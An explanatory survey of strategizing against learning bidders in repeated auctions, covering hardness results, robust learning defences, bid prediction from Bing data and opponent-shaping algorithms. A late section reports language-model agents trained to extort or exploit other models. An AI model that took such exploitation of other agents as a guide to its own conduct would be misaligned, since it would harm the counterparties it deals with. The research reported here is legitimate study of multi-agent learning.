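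The same fixed mix earns at least as much against exponential weights in ordinary rounds. By exploiting the learner's delay, an optimizer can sometimes earn up to η/2 more per round, where η is the learning rate and payoffs are between −1 and 1. In matching pennies, it can do this by alternating between heads and tails. After each heads, the learner leans slightly towards the reply to heads, but the optimizer then plays tails. At a learning rate of 0.01, this earns the optimizer 0.005 per round.

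Outside zero-sum games, the best plan can be hard to compute. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis considered a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. They built games in which the optimizer can earn the maximum, T, only if a given network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, and otherwise earns at most T − 1. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem, so no efficient algorithm can approximate the best plan to any desired precision unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

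This result left a large gap, because losing one point out of T hardly matters in a long game and a learner that always follows the leading action isn't a no-regret learner. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) closed much of the gap in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose average payoff against exponential weights comes within some constant c of the best possible. Their proof relies on a version of the travelling salesman problem that is hard to solve to within about 0.2%, so c may be small.

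In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that can randomize, in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. In their games, the optimizer must activate points in a network to collect rewards from them, and activating two connected points triggers a response from the learner that limits the reward. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal a large set of unconnected points, and finding such a set is also hard. They also showed that planning remains easy in zero-sum games. If the optimizer plays its best response to the learner's current mix in each round, it earns at most the learner's regret less than the best plan would.

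Most of the games that a bidder would care about fall between these results. The hardness proofs use specially built games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, although it can grow very slowly. They therefore don't cover a fixed auction with, for example, 100 possible bids. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman also cite efficient methods for games with two actions per player and for learners with short memories. In the standard first-price auction, the problem is easy because a fixed commitment is nearly optimal. But nobody has found a general method for planning against learners with private, changing values.

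### How a learner can protect itself

In the example with free items, the buyer with value 1/2 would have averaged 1/6 per round instead of zero if it had imitated its own behaviour at value 1/4 and stopped two thirds of the way through. Braverman and colleagues used this observation to design a defence. Their buyer runs a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each value, and each copy can choose either a bid or the option "act as if my value were lower". The buyer then has no regret about not imitating its lower-value self, and the seller can earn no more than Myerson's revenue in the long run.

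For games without private values, low swap regret is the general defence against exploitation. Hartline describes a standard way to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Yishay Mansour and colleagues proved in 2022 that this defence is also necessary, because for any learner with high swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can exploit it.

With private values, a learner's strategy is a plan that assigns an action to every value. *Polytope swap regret*, which Mansour and colleagues introduced, measures how much the learner could have gained by consistently replacing each plan with another. When several mixtures of plans produce the same behaviour, it uses the mixture that makes the regret smallest. Mansour and colleagues proved that keeping this regret low is enough to hold an optimizer to its Stackelberg value. Rubinstein and Zhao proved that it is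 also necessary, provided no value is vanishingly rare. The original algorithm took exponential time, though later researchers found an efficient one for a related measure.

Protection against the seller alone is simpler. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Junyao Zhao, January 2026) calls an algorithm *strategically robust* if, when all bidders use it, the seller's long-run average revenue cannot exceed Myerson's optimal revenue. This must hold for any value distributions, even if the seller changes the auction every round. The only restrictions on the auctions are that a higher bid can't lower the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

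Zhao's method adjusts what share of the bidder's values gets each bid, with higher values getting higher bids, rather than keeping a separate record for each value as an ordinary learner does. After each round, the bidder calculates, for each share, how fast its expected payoff would change if that share grew slightly. It then gives these rates of change to any standard no-regret algorithm as if they were the payoffs of the bids.

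To see why this helps, suppose a single buyer has values uniform on [0, 1] and can bid only 0 or 1. It bids 1 when its value is above a threshold θ, so it bids 0 with probability θ. If a bid of 1 wins the item at price p, the slope of the buyer's payoff in θ is p − θ. The buyer runs the exponential weights algorithm on the two bids, using p − θ as the payoff for bidding 0 and zero as the payoff for bidding 1.

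If the seller gives the item away for the first half of the rounds and then charges 1, an ordinary mean-based buyer with value v builds up a credit of v in every free round, which the seller later uses up. The robust buyer's credit grows by only θ per round, and θ shrinks towards zero as the buyer learns to accept the free item at almost every value, so the credit soon runs out once the price jumps. Over 10,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting threshold of 1/2, the calculated revenue per round is 0.076 from the robust buyer and 0.347 from the ordinary one. The best fixed price earns 0.25 per round from either.

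The same case shows how the proof works. In each round, the seller earns p(1 − θ). A truthful auction with a price of θ would earn θ(1 − θ), which is never more than Myerson's revenue. The difference, (p − θ)(1 − θ), equals the regret of exponential weights in that round relative to choosing the bid of 0 with certainty. The seller's total gain over Myerson's auction therefore can't exceed the algorithm's regret. Zhao proved that a similar relation holds with many bids and many bidders.

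### What robustness costs

A robust method can learn as fast as an ordinary one. With exponential weights, Zhao's method has regret on the order of √(T log K) for K possible bids, which is the ordinary rate. With n bidders, the seller can gain at most n times this regret bound over Myerson's revenue. For two bidders, 100 bids and a million rounds, that is about 4,300 times the highest possible price, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding bound for the method of Braverman and colleagues grows like T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for the same number of rounds.

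The method requires more information than the older one, which needs only the result of the bid the buyer actually made. The bidder must know its own value distribution and find out after each round what every possible bid would have won and cost. In a first-price auction, the highest competing bid is enough to work this out.

The guarantee caps the seller's revenue at Myerson's, but it doesn't give bidders the extra profit they could make by misleading a seller who learns, or protect them from a rival bidder who plans against them.

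A robust buyer may even miss deals that would benefit both sides. Braverman and colleagues asked whether a buyer could ever gain from being exploitable, and in the uniform case it can. If the seller gives the item away for a share s of the rounds and then charges 1, an ordinary mean-based buyer earns s²/2 per round and the seller earns −s · ln(s).

| Seller's policy | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
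|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Free for 60% of rounds, then 1 | 0.306 | 0.18 |
| Free for 50% of rounds, then 1 | 0.347 | 0.125 |
| Free for 37% of rounds, then 1 | 0.368 | 0.068 |

With 60% of the rounds free, both sides earn more than under the fixed price, because buyers who would have refused to pay 1/2 also get the item. But a seller who could choose any of these schedules would make only 37% of the rounds free, leaving the buyer with about half of what it would earn under the fixed price. With a more elaborate schedule, the seller could take nearly everything. Being exploitable therefore helps the buyer only if something else limits the seller.

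### Regret that counts the other side's reaction

Swap regret, like ordinary regret, holds the other side's past moves fixed. *Policy regret* also accounts for how the other side would have reacted to different behaviour. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) applies the idea to a buyer whose seller adapts. A no-policy-regret buyer evaluates alternative bids against the auctions the seller would have run in response.

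*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) develops a broader version of policy regret called *Repeated Policy Regret*. It compares a player's results with what the best alternative sequence of strategies would have achieved, with every opponent reacting to the changed history. These alternatives can change over time and respond to what the opponents do, whereas an earlier version for games allowed only a single fixed action as the alternative and required that opponents hardly react to recent moves.

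In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and earn 0.6 per round, while players who always defect earn 0.2. Tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret, because defecting against an opponent who kept cooperating would have earned more. Its Repeated Policy Regret is low, because the opponent would have retaliated. A measure that includes the rival's reaction would give each linear shader at the first-price equilibrium a regret of about 0.025 per round, the amount it could have gained from the best commitment.

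No algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate forever or defect forever depending on the player's first move, and the player would learn which move was right too late to change it. Liu and colleagues proved that low regret requires limits on how much opponents remember and on how much the alternative strategies remember and change. Exponential weights seems a poor fit for such limits because it weights payoffs from the first round as heavily as those from the latest.

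Even with these limits, the regret is hard to minimize, because a player's strategy shapes the history of play, which affects its later payoffs. Liu and colleagues give one algorithm that relies on a general-purpose solver for hard optimization problems and another that minimizes a simplified, linear form of the regret. A third minimizes the regret directly when opponents change their strategies slowly. This condition is less restrictive than requiring their moves to change slowly. A tit-for-tat player may switch moves every round, but its strategy never changes, so a learner can still discover how it reacts.

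## Predicting the bids of real advertisers

The optimizers in these theories know the other side's payoffs and learning rule. Real advertisers reveal neither, so anyone predicting their next bids has to infer both from their past bids. Most research on this uses data from search engines, which record every bid and can calculate what a different bid would have won and cost.

### Inferring a value from past bids

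The traditional method assumes that an advertiser's bid is already a best response to the competition, and calculates the value for which that would be true. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that advertisers have low regret. They estimated each advertiser's regret together with its value, because an observer doesn't know how low the regret is.

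Suppose a bidder takes part in ten second-price auctions. The highest rival bid is 0.2 in four of them, 0.5 in four and 0.8 in two. The bidder varies its bids, wins three auctions at 0.2 and two at 0.5, and pays 1.6 in total. If it had always bid 0.6, it would have won eight auctions for 2.8. The three extra wins would have cost 1.2, so a bidder with value v would have gained 3v − 1.2 in total, or 0.3v − 0.12 per round. Its regret per round, ε, must be at least that much. In general, for every alternative bid b,

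v · ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε,

where ΔP and ΔC are the changes per round in the bidder's chance of winning and in its payment. In this history, there are only four different results that a fixed bid could have had.

| Fixed bid | Auctions won | Total paid | Condition on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 0 | v ≥ 0.32 − 2ε |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | v ≥ 0.8 − 10ε |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | 8 | 2.8 | v ≤ 0.4 + 3.3ε |
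| Above 0.8 | 10 | 4.4 | v ≤ 0.56 + 2ε |

The pairs of v and ε that meet all four conditions form the *rationalizable set*. Plotted with value v on the horizontal axis and regret ε on the vertical axis, the set is a wedge pointing downward.

| Regret per round | Values consistent with the bids |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | none |
| 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.73 |

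The tip gives the best single estimate of the bidder's value, 0.5. An observer who thinks the bidder's regret could be as high as 0.10 learns very little about the value. To compare ads of different sizes, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the value with the smallest regret relative to the payoff of the best fixed bid. In the example, that value is also 0.5, with a relative regret of 25%.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing accounts in the same industry, whose owners changed their bids up to several times an hour. In a typical account, the average bid was about 60% of the estimated value. About 30% of the ads had almost no regret, and the rest had relative regrets spread fairly evenly up to 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid for those ads. The researchers could not check the estimated values,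 because Microsoft doesn't know what a click is worth to its advertisers.

### A test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on data from an experiment in which they had assigned the values themselves. They recruited 120 people to play advertisers in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and each auction sold five ad positions. Participants could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the participant.

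Half of the groups used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment rule, under which truthful bidding is always optimal. The others used the generalized second-price (GSP) rule, which is common in search advertising. Under GSP, each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position, and truthful bidding is not generally optimal. Nisan and Noti estimated everyone's value from the last 750 auctions and compared the results with those of standard methods.

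| Payment rule | Assumption behind the estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Truthful bids on average | 23.4% |
| GSP | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best response to the range of competing bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.6% |

(The errors are root mean squares, which give large mistakes extra weight.)

The weaker assumption did not reduce accuracy, although its advantage under GSP was statistically significant only over the last method. It also fit the participants' behaviour better, since they never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more and more often. But an error of about a quarter is large enough to mistake one participant for another with a neighbouring value.

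All the methods did worst on participants with low values. Those with the lowest value earned less than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value fell short by less than 6%. Low-value participants kept overbidding, perhaps out of frustration at losing. Under GSP, the smallest-regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, estimating 21 coins as about 29. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so the cause was the participants' weak position rather than their character. The high regrets on Bing may therefore have come partly from advertisers with stronger rivals, and not only from those who were still learning.

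### Predicting the next bid

Predicting bids also requires knowing how a bidder updates them. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) estimated both a bidder's value and the updating rule from two weeks of Bing data on 13 popular keywords. They averaged each bidder's bids by the hour and kept several thousand bidders who were active for at least 100 hours and varied their bids.

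For each hour, Microsoft's records gave the probability of a click, x(b), and the price per click, p(b), that a bidder would have faced at different bids b. A bidder who values a click at v has the payoff (v − p(b)) · x(b). To estimate v, Noti and Syrgkanis averaged all candidate values, giving much more weight to those that implied low regret. This proved more stable than picking the value with the smallest regret.

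Their main model is the naive learner's gradient step, calculated from the last hour's payoffs. They chose the learning rate that best fitted each bidder's earlier bids. They compared this model with five other rules that use the same payoffs:

- *Best response* jumps to the bid that would have earned the most in the last hour.
- *Half-step best response* moves halfway there.
- *Cautious best response* maximizes the last hour's payoff minus a penalty for changing the bid.
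- *Follow the leader* picks the bid that would have earned the most over all past hours.
- *Regularized leader* does the same but gives recent hours more weight and penalizes high bids.

The competing time-series models did not use payoffs. A linear model, a random forest and a neural network each used the bidder's last two bids, while Facebook's forecasting program Prophet used all earlier bids with their dates and times.

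In the stable test, the models learned from the first 90% of each bidder's hours and predicted the rest, about 20 hours on average. In the shifted test, which covered 260 bidders and 762 days, they learned from bids made at night and predicted the 12 hours starting at 10 a.m. on days when daytime bids were significantly higher. Each test had an easier version, in which the models received each actual bid before predicting the next, and a harder one, in which they predicted the whole series without receiving any new bids. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding outliers.

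| Model | Stable, next hour | Stable, whole series | Shifted, next hour | Shifted, whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 16.5 |
| Cautious best response | – | 11.8 | – | 17.3 |
| Regularized leader | – | 15.2 | – | 17.2 |
| Follow the leader | – | 23.8 | – | 16.8 |
| Half-step best response | – | 25.3 | – | 17.7 |
| Best response | 27.4 | 27.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Linear | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 22.1 |
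| Random forest | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Neural network | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 22.6 |
| Prophet | 10.1 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 19.1 |

In stable conditions, knowing what a bidder wants did not improve on predictions made from its last two bids. The gradient step tied with the linear model in predicting the next hour and was slightly worse over the whole series. Best response predicted poorly because real bidders change their bids gradually. Among the rules based on payoffs, the two with the lowest errors both keep the next bid close to the current one.

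When conditions shifted, the gradient step had the lowest error in both versions, though its lead over the linear model and the neural network was not statistically significant for next-hour predictions. The time-series models kept predicting bids close to the night-time level, while the gradient step's predictions rose to the daytime level because it used the new click and price data that arrived every hour, even when it received no new bids.

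Much of its advantage may come from those data rather than from the theory of learning. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network the same information, it went from last place in the shifted series to an error only slightly above that of the gradient step. The time-series models were also at a disadvantage because they had no daytime bids to learn from. With a few complete days of data, they might have learned that some advertisers bid more in the daytime. The test also didn't include a change in the auction's rules, and the effect of such a change is what a platform would most like to predict.

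### Bidders who want to be seen

Noti and Syrgkanis improved the gradient model by supposing that advertisers care about visibility as well as profit. They defined a bid's visibility, s(b), as its probability of a click divided by the highest probability that any bid could achieve. A bidder with a target visibility s₀ then maximizes

(v − p(b)) · x(b) − ½α(s(b) − s₀)²,

where α measures how much it cares about the target. (They print a plus sign before the last term, which would reward bidders for missing the target, so this is presumably a misprint.)

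Fitting α and s₀ to each bidder cut the median error over the whole stable series from 9.3% to 7.8%. Predictions improved for 68% of bidders and got more than 10% worse for 13%. Noti and Syrgkanis conclude that many advertisers value having their ads seen as well as clicked. They did not report whether the extra term also helps when conditions shift.

Budgets raise a similar problem. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that advertisers often cannot put an exact value on a click, which is one reason they give their software a budget and a goal instead. Suppose a budget-pacing bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.8 in second-price auctions. Its bids look the same as those of a truthful bidder with a value of 0.8. But if prices rise, the pacing bidder lowers its bids, while the truthful bidder has no reason to change. An observer who inferred a value of 0.8 would therefore wrongly predict that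 the bids would stay at 0.8.

### How quickly advertisers react

More recent data suggest that many advertisers hardly react from hour to hour. In *Auctions Meet Bandits*, Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2025) studied a week of bids on 1,800 keywords in a large Asian app store, which sells one ad position per search by second-price auction and charges only when a user installs the app. The bid never changed in 38% of ad-keyword combinations, and the median standard deviation was 3.9% of the average bid. Noti and Syrgkanis excluded bidders who never changed their bids, so their prediction errors are probably larger than they would be for a typical advertiser.

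The app store also provides a rare test of whether real bidders try to influence a seller that learns. The store ranks ads by the bid times an estimated installation rate. It starts every new ad at an estimate of 10%, although the median new ad has a rate of 0.13%. It corrects the estimate only when the ad wins and users see it. Until then, a new ad can push up the price that an established winner pays. The winner could lower its bid for a while, let the newcomer win, and pay less once the store has lowered its estimate of the newcomer's rate.

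Rashid and colleagues found no sign of this. An established advertiser's average bid was almost the same as in the previous hour, and it did not measurably respond when a newcomer raised the advertiser's costs. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that the vast majority of bidders put no weight on future payoffs. These bidders may not have been paying attention to the opportunity, but they behaved like naive learners. Their steady bids don't prove that they react slowly to everything, because a truthful bidder in a second-price auction has no immediate reason to respond to a higher price.

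A change of auction format gives bidders a reason to respond. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) covers publishers that switched from second-price to first-price auctions at different times. Prices rose after the switch, but for publishers that switched later the increase tended to fade, although how much it faded depended on the statistical method. This pattern would fit bidders who shaded their bids too little at first and gradually learned to shade more.

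Even platforms find it hard to measure how advertisers respond to a change in the auction. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues explain in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) that a platform usually tests a change on 1% of auctions or fewer. If the change makes clicks 10% more expensive in those auctions, an advertiser's average cost rises by only about 0.1%, too little to notice.

They proposed predicting the response from past choices instead. Their algorithm tracks every set of values that could explain an advertiser's choices with low regret, and predicts the option that is best for the largest part of that collection. They proved a limit on how much worse its predictions can be than the best choices, but the limit grows with the fourth power of the number of options. With 10 possible bids, a million rounds and a total regret of 100 for the advertiser, the limit is about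 14 million, ignoring constants. If values and costs lie between 0 and 1, nobody could lose that much in a million rounds, so the guarantee is uninformative at this scale.

### What a single bidder could do

A rival bidder has much less information than a platform. Hartline explains that to infer an advertiser's value from regret, an analyst must know what the advertiser would have won and paid at other bids, or estimate it from random experiments in the advertiser's own bidding. According to Google's *Use auction insights to compare performance*, a search advertiser can see six statistics about its competition, such as how often its ads appear alongside a competitor's. None of them is a bid, and Google shows nothing if the advertiser's ads appear in less than 10% of the auctions they could have appeared in.

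Buyers on Google's ad exchange see more. According to Google's *Bid data sharing*, they learn the lowest bid that would have won, whether they win or lose. If a buyer has only one rival and the reserve is low, this number is the rival's bid. The buyer also knows its own bids, so it can calculate what the rival would have won and paid at any other bid, and could then draw the rival's rationalizable set. With several rivals, the number is only the highest of their bids, and the buyer can't tell whose it is.

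Even a good forecast of a rival's next bid doesn't tell a bidder how to influence that bid. The models of Noti and Syrgkanis take the competition in each hour as given. In principle, a bidder that knew a rival's value and learning rate could calculate how changing its own bid would change the slope of the rival's payoff. LOLA's shaping term is based on the same calculation. But none of these studies tested such a prediction, and the effect may be too small to detect. In the first-price auction between linear shaders, a bidder that drops from 0.5 to 0.4 of its value lowers its rival's next bid by 3.6%, less than half the average error of the best next-hour forecasts on Bing. If the bidder stays at 0.4, the rival's bids eventually fall by about 13%. That would be easier to detect, but the bidder would have to separate its own influence from the effects of other changes in the market over that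 time.

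## Learning to influence other learners from experience

The methods for influencing a rival calculate its response from a known or assumed learning rule. A bidder could instead learn by practice, facing learning rivals repeatedly, each time from the start of their learning, and keeping the behaviour that earned it the most over the whole run.

### A game played over another player's learning

Lu, Willi and colleagues built the M-FOS algorithm on this idea in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). M-FOS plays a *meta-game* in which each move is a strategy for a whole episode of the ordinary game.

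| Part of the meta-game | Meaning | Example with two linear shaders |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-state | Both players' strategies in the last episode | The fractions α₁ and α₂ |
| Meta-action | The agent's own strategy for the next episode | A new α₁, kept for 1,000 auctions |
| Meta-reward | The agent's total payoff in that episode | Its profit over those auctions |

Training repeats the following steps:

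1. Give both players random strategies.
2. Play an episode and record the agent's payoff.
3. Let the opponent update its strategy by its own method, while the agent picks its next strategy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 100 times in the simplest games.
5. Adjust the agent's rule for picking strategies so as to raise its total payoff over all the episodes, then start again with a new opponent.

The last step doesn't require the opponent's gradient or payoffs. Lu and colleagues tried two general-purpose methods for it: proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and a genetic algorithm, which makes random variations and keeps the best.

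In the first-price auction between linear shaders, M-FOS could discover the best commitment, which is to bid 0.28 of value in every episode. Against a rival that slowly follows the slope of its own payoff, this commitment earns about 0.192. Varying the fraction over time would add almost nothing, since by direct calculation no sequence of fractions averages more than about that amount in the long run.

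### What M-FOS learned to do

Varying the strategy works much better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS scored −0.51 per round against a naive learner, while LOLA scored −1.30. The naive learner scored −2.14 against M-FOS, less than it would have got by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then switched between defecting and *extortion*, a strategy that rewards cooperation just enough to keep it worthwhile and takes most of the gain. A naive learner takes several updates to stop cooperating with a defector, and M-FOS exploited this delay.

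M-FOS also beat LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with the genetic algorithm. With PPO, the two players earned −1.03 and −1.02, close to full cooperation. The main results show the better training method for each pairing, so they probably overstate what a single training run would achieve.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Whoever swerves loses a little, but both lose heavily if neither does. After its first update, LOLA commits to driving straight. M-FOS can plan far ahead, but this helped little when it started from a random strategy, because LOLA committed first. M-FOS gave way and scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening strategy, it scored 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

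Two M-FOS players can train together without predicting each other's predictions, because each learns from the results. Such training is unstable from a random start, so Lu and colleagues first paired M-FOS only with naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS players. The final players mostly used tit-for-tat and earned −1.01 each.

### Shaper and the two kinds of memory

In larger games, a strategy is a neural network with too many parameters to read or choose directly, so M-FOS uses two networks, one that plays the game and another that uses the last episode to adjust how the first one plays. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) replaced them with Shaper, a single network with a running memory.

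Shaper's memory stores two kinds of information. *History* is what has happened in the current episode, which a player needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat. *Context* is what happened in earlier episodes, which shows how the opponent is learning. Shaper keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when it meets a new opponent.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of context by having the opponent stop learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Shaper switched to exploiting the opponent's fixed strategy and scored −0.8 per round. A version without context didn't adapt and scored −1.25. A bidder might need the same ability when a rival's software stops learning.

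They also used a harder version of the dilemma, in which players walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two players interact, the mix of coins each holds sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. When a naive learner played against Shaper, the learner earned 21.49 and Shaper earned 22.44. Shaper influenced the learner by picking up most of the coins early, especially the "defect" ones, so that the learner mainly experienced the rewards of cooperating.

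High scores don't always show that an agent has influenced its opponent's learning. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could take every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner never learned anything. A bidder that always outbids a new rival could have the same effect in an auction.

### Changing what the opponent's actions are worth

A cheaper approach is to predict how an opponent acts instead of how it learns. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that the opponent prefers actions with higher long-run payoffs. If Q(b) is the opponent's estimated long-run payoff from action b, it chooses b with probability

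exp(Q(b)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all its actions).

Suppose a rival bidder expects the same long-run payoff from a high bid and a low one, so it chooses each half the time. If the other bidder starts to answer high bids aggressively and this lowers their value to the rival by 0.5, the rival will bid low 62% of the time. LOQA calculates how changes in its agent's strategy would alter the rival's values. When a rival's action has benefited the agent, LOQA changes the agent's strategy so that the action has a higher payoff for the rival.

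LOQA requires no simulated updates or second derivatives. On the smallest Coin Game grid, 3 by 3, it needed two hours of training, compared with eight for POLA. All its runs met the researchers' strictest standard on grids up to 6 by 6, while no POLA or M-FOS run did on any grid larger than 3 by 3. But LOQA works only with a limited set of actions, and Aghajohari and colleagues note that it can't influence opponents that don't choose actions based on estimates of their value.

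### The Advantage Alignment formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the calculation to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's *advantage* is how much more it earns than the player expected on average in that situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

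A₁(t) + βγ · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] · A₂(t).

- A₁(t) is what the current action gains the player itself.
- The bracket measures how well the player has done in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting most. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.
- A₂(t) is what the current round gains the opponent.
- β is how strongly the opponent is assumed to favour actions that pay it more.

Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and the player's advantage was 2 one step ago and 1 two steps ago. The bracket is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. If the current action has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and 1 for the opponent, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.61 × 1 = 1.85, so the player learns to repeat an action that helps the opponent even though it reduces the player's own immediate return. If the earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the result would be −2.85, and the player would learn to avoid the action.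 In the prisoner's dilemma, this formula produced strategies close to tit-for-tat.

(One printed version of the formula includes the current round in the bracket, but the derivation leaves it out.)

Advantage Alignment could influence a rival only through strategies that respond to past bids. If bids don't depend on earlier rounds, as in linear shading, and values are drawn afresh each time, a bidder's past advantages are unrelated to the current round. If estimated accurately, those advantages average zero, so the formula's added term does too. The bidder then learns like a naive one and couldn't find the commitment to 0.28.

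Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term doesn't move players away from a Nash equilibrium. As with SOS, the benefit has to come from reaching a better equilibrium. A repeated game has many more equilibria when players remember past rounds.

### An economy with eight agents

Unlike LOQA, Advantage Alignment can handle continuous choices, such as bids or amounts of money. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies it to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. With the simulator's original settings, even extreme rewards for climate-friendly investment hardly changed the outcome. The paper therefore makes spending on climate risk 70 times as effective, which creates a conflict between individual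 and collective interests.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended up with more total wealth than those trained with PPO, including PPO agents with climate incentives. They spent less on reducing climate risk but reached the same final level of risk, because they spent when it mattered most and shared the cost. PPO agents no longer found the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors when each agent received the sum of all rewards, which might seem a simpler way to get cooperation.

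This is weaker evidence about influencing independent rivals, because one network controlled all the companies, another controlled all the investors, and training used everyone's rewards. The researchers also traced part of the success to estimates of expected payoffs that lag behind while strategies are improving, which tends to make past advantages positive. The formula then rewards each agent for the others' gains, whether or not the agent can influence them. This effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may already have settled into cooperating.

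### Language models that influence each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts Shaper to language models. Both players were Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In place of Shaper's memory, the influencing agent's prompt contained the last moves and a running count of past outcomes. Its opponent updated after each episode of 20 rounds, while the influencing agent updated only after five episodes. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

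| Game | Two naive learners | Influencing agent | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Dilemma with a bonus for cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, while the influencing agent led its partner to hunt the stag in every run. In the last game, the researchers raised the influencing agent's payoff for mutual cooperation so that cooperating became its best outcome. The agent thus helped or exploited its opponent depending on which served its own goal.

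Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode was not enough to produce these results. But the influencing agent's summary also covered earlier episodes, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the extra information from that of the training method. The researchers also measured payoffs on pairs that had trained together. They varied how cooperative the opponent was at the start, but they trained a new agent against each opponent, so the results don't show how an agent would do against one it hadn't trained with.

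Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all three games tested, and the resulting agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a naive learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it. Training requires the other players' rewards, but the finished agent needs only its own observations.

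A language model can also adapt during a conversation without any change to its parameters. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied small networks with this ability in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, and had to work out which it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect if the researchers told them who their opponent was or removed the fixed strategies.

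Weis and colleagues explain this result in three steps, which they tested separately. An agent trained against varied opponents learned to find the best response within an episode. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting this adaptability. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. If bidding agents adapt the same way, a rival could influence them even when nobody is retraining them.

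### Using these methods in an auction

None of these studies tested its method in an auction, and there appears to be no published auction test of M-FOS, Shaper, LOQA or Advantage Alignment. Hu and colleagues tested only the older LOLA and SOS alongside their own algorithm. Lu and colleagues mention trading models as a possible future use of M-FOS.

The closest experiment to an auction is probably a negotiation game that Duque and colleagues used. Two agents simultaneously request shares of several items, and if their requests for an item add up to more than is available, they divide it in proportion to those requests. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both ask for everything, each gets half of each item, worth 3 in total. If each asks only for its favourite, each gets 5. PPO agents asked for everything, while Advantage Alignment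 agents learned to leave each other the preferred items. However, the agents could see each other's values, which bidders normally can't.

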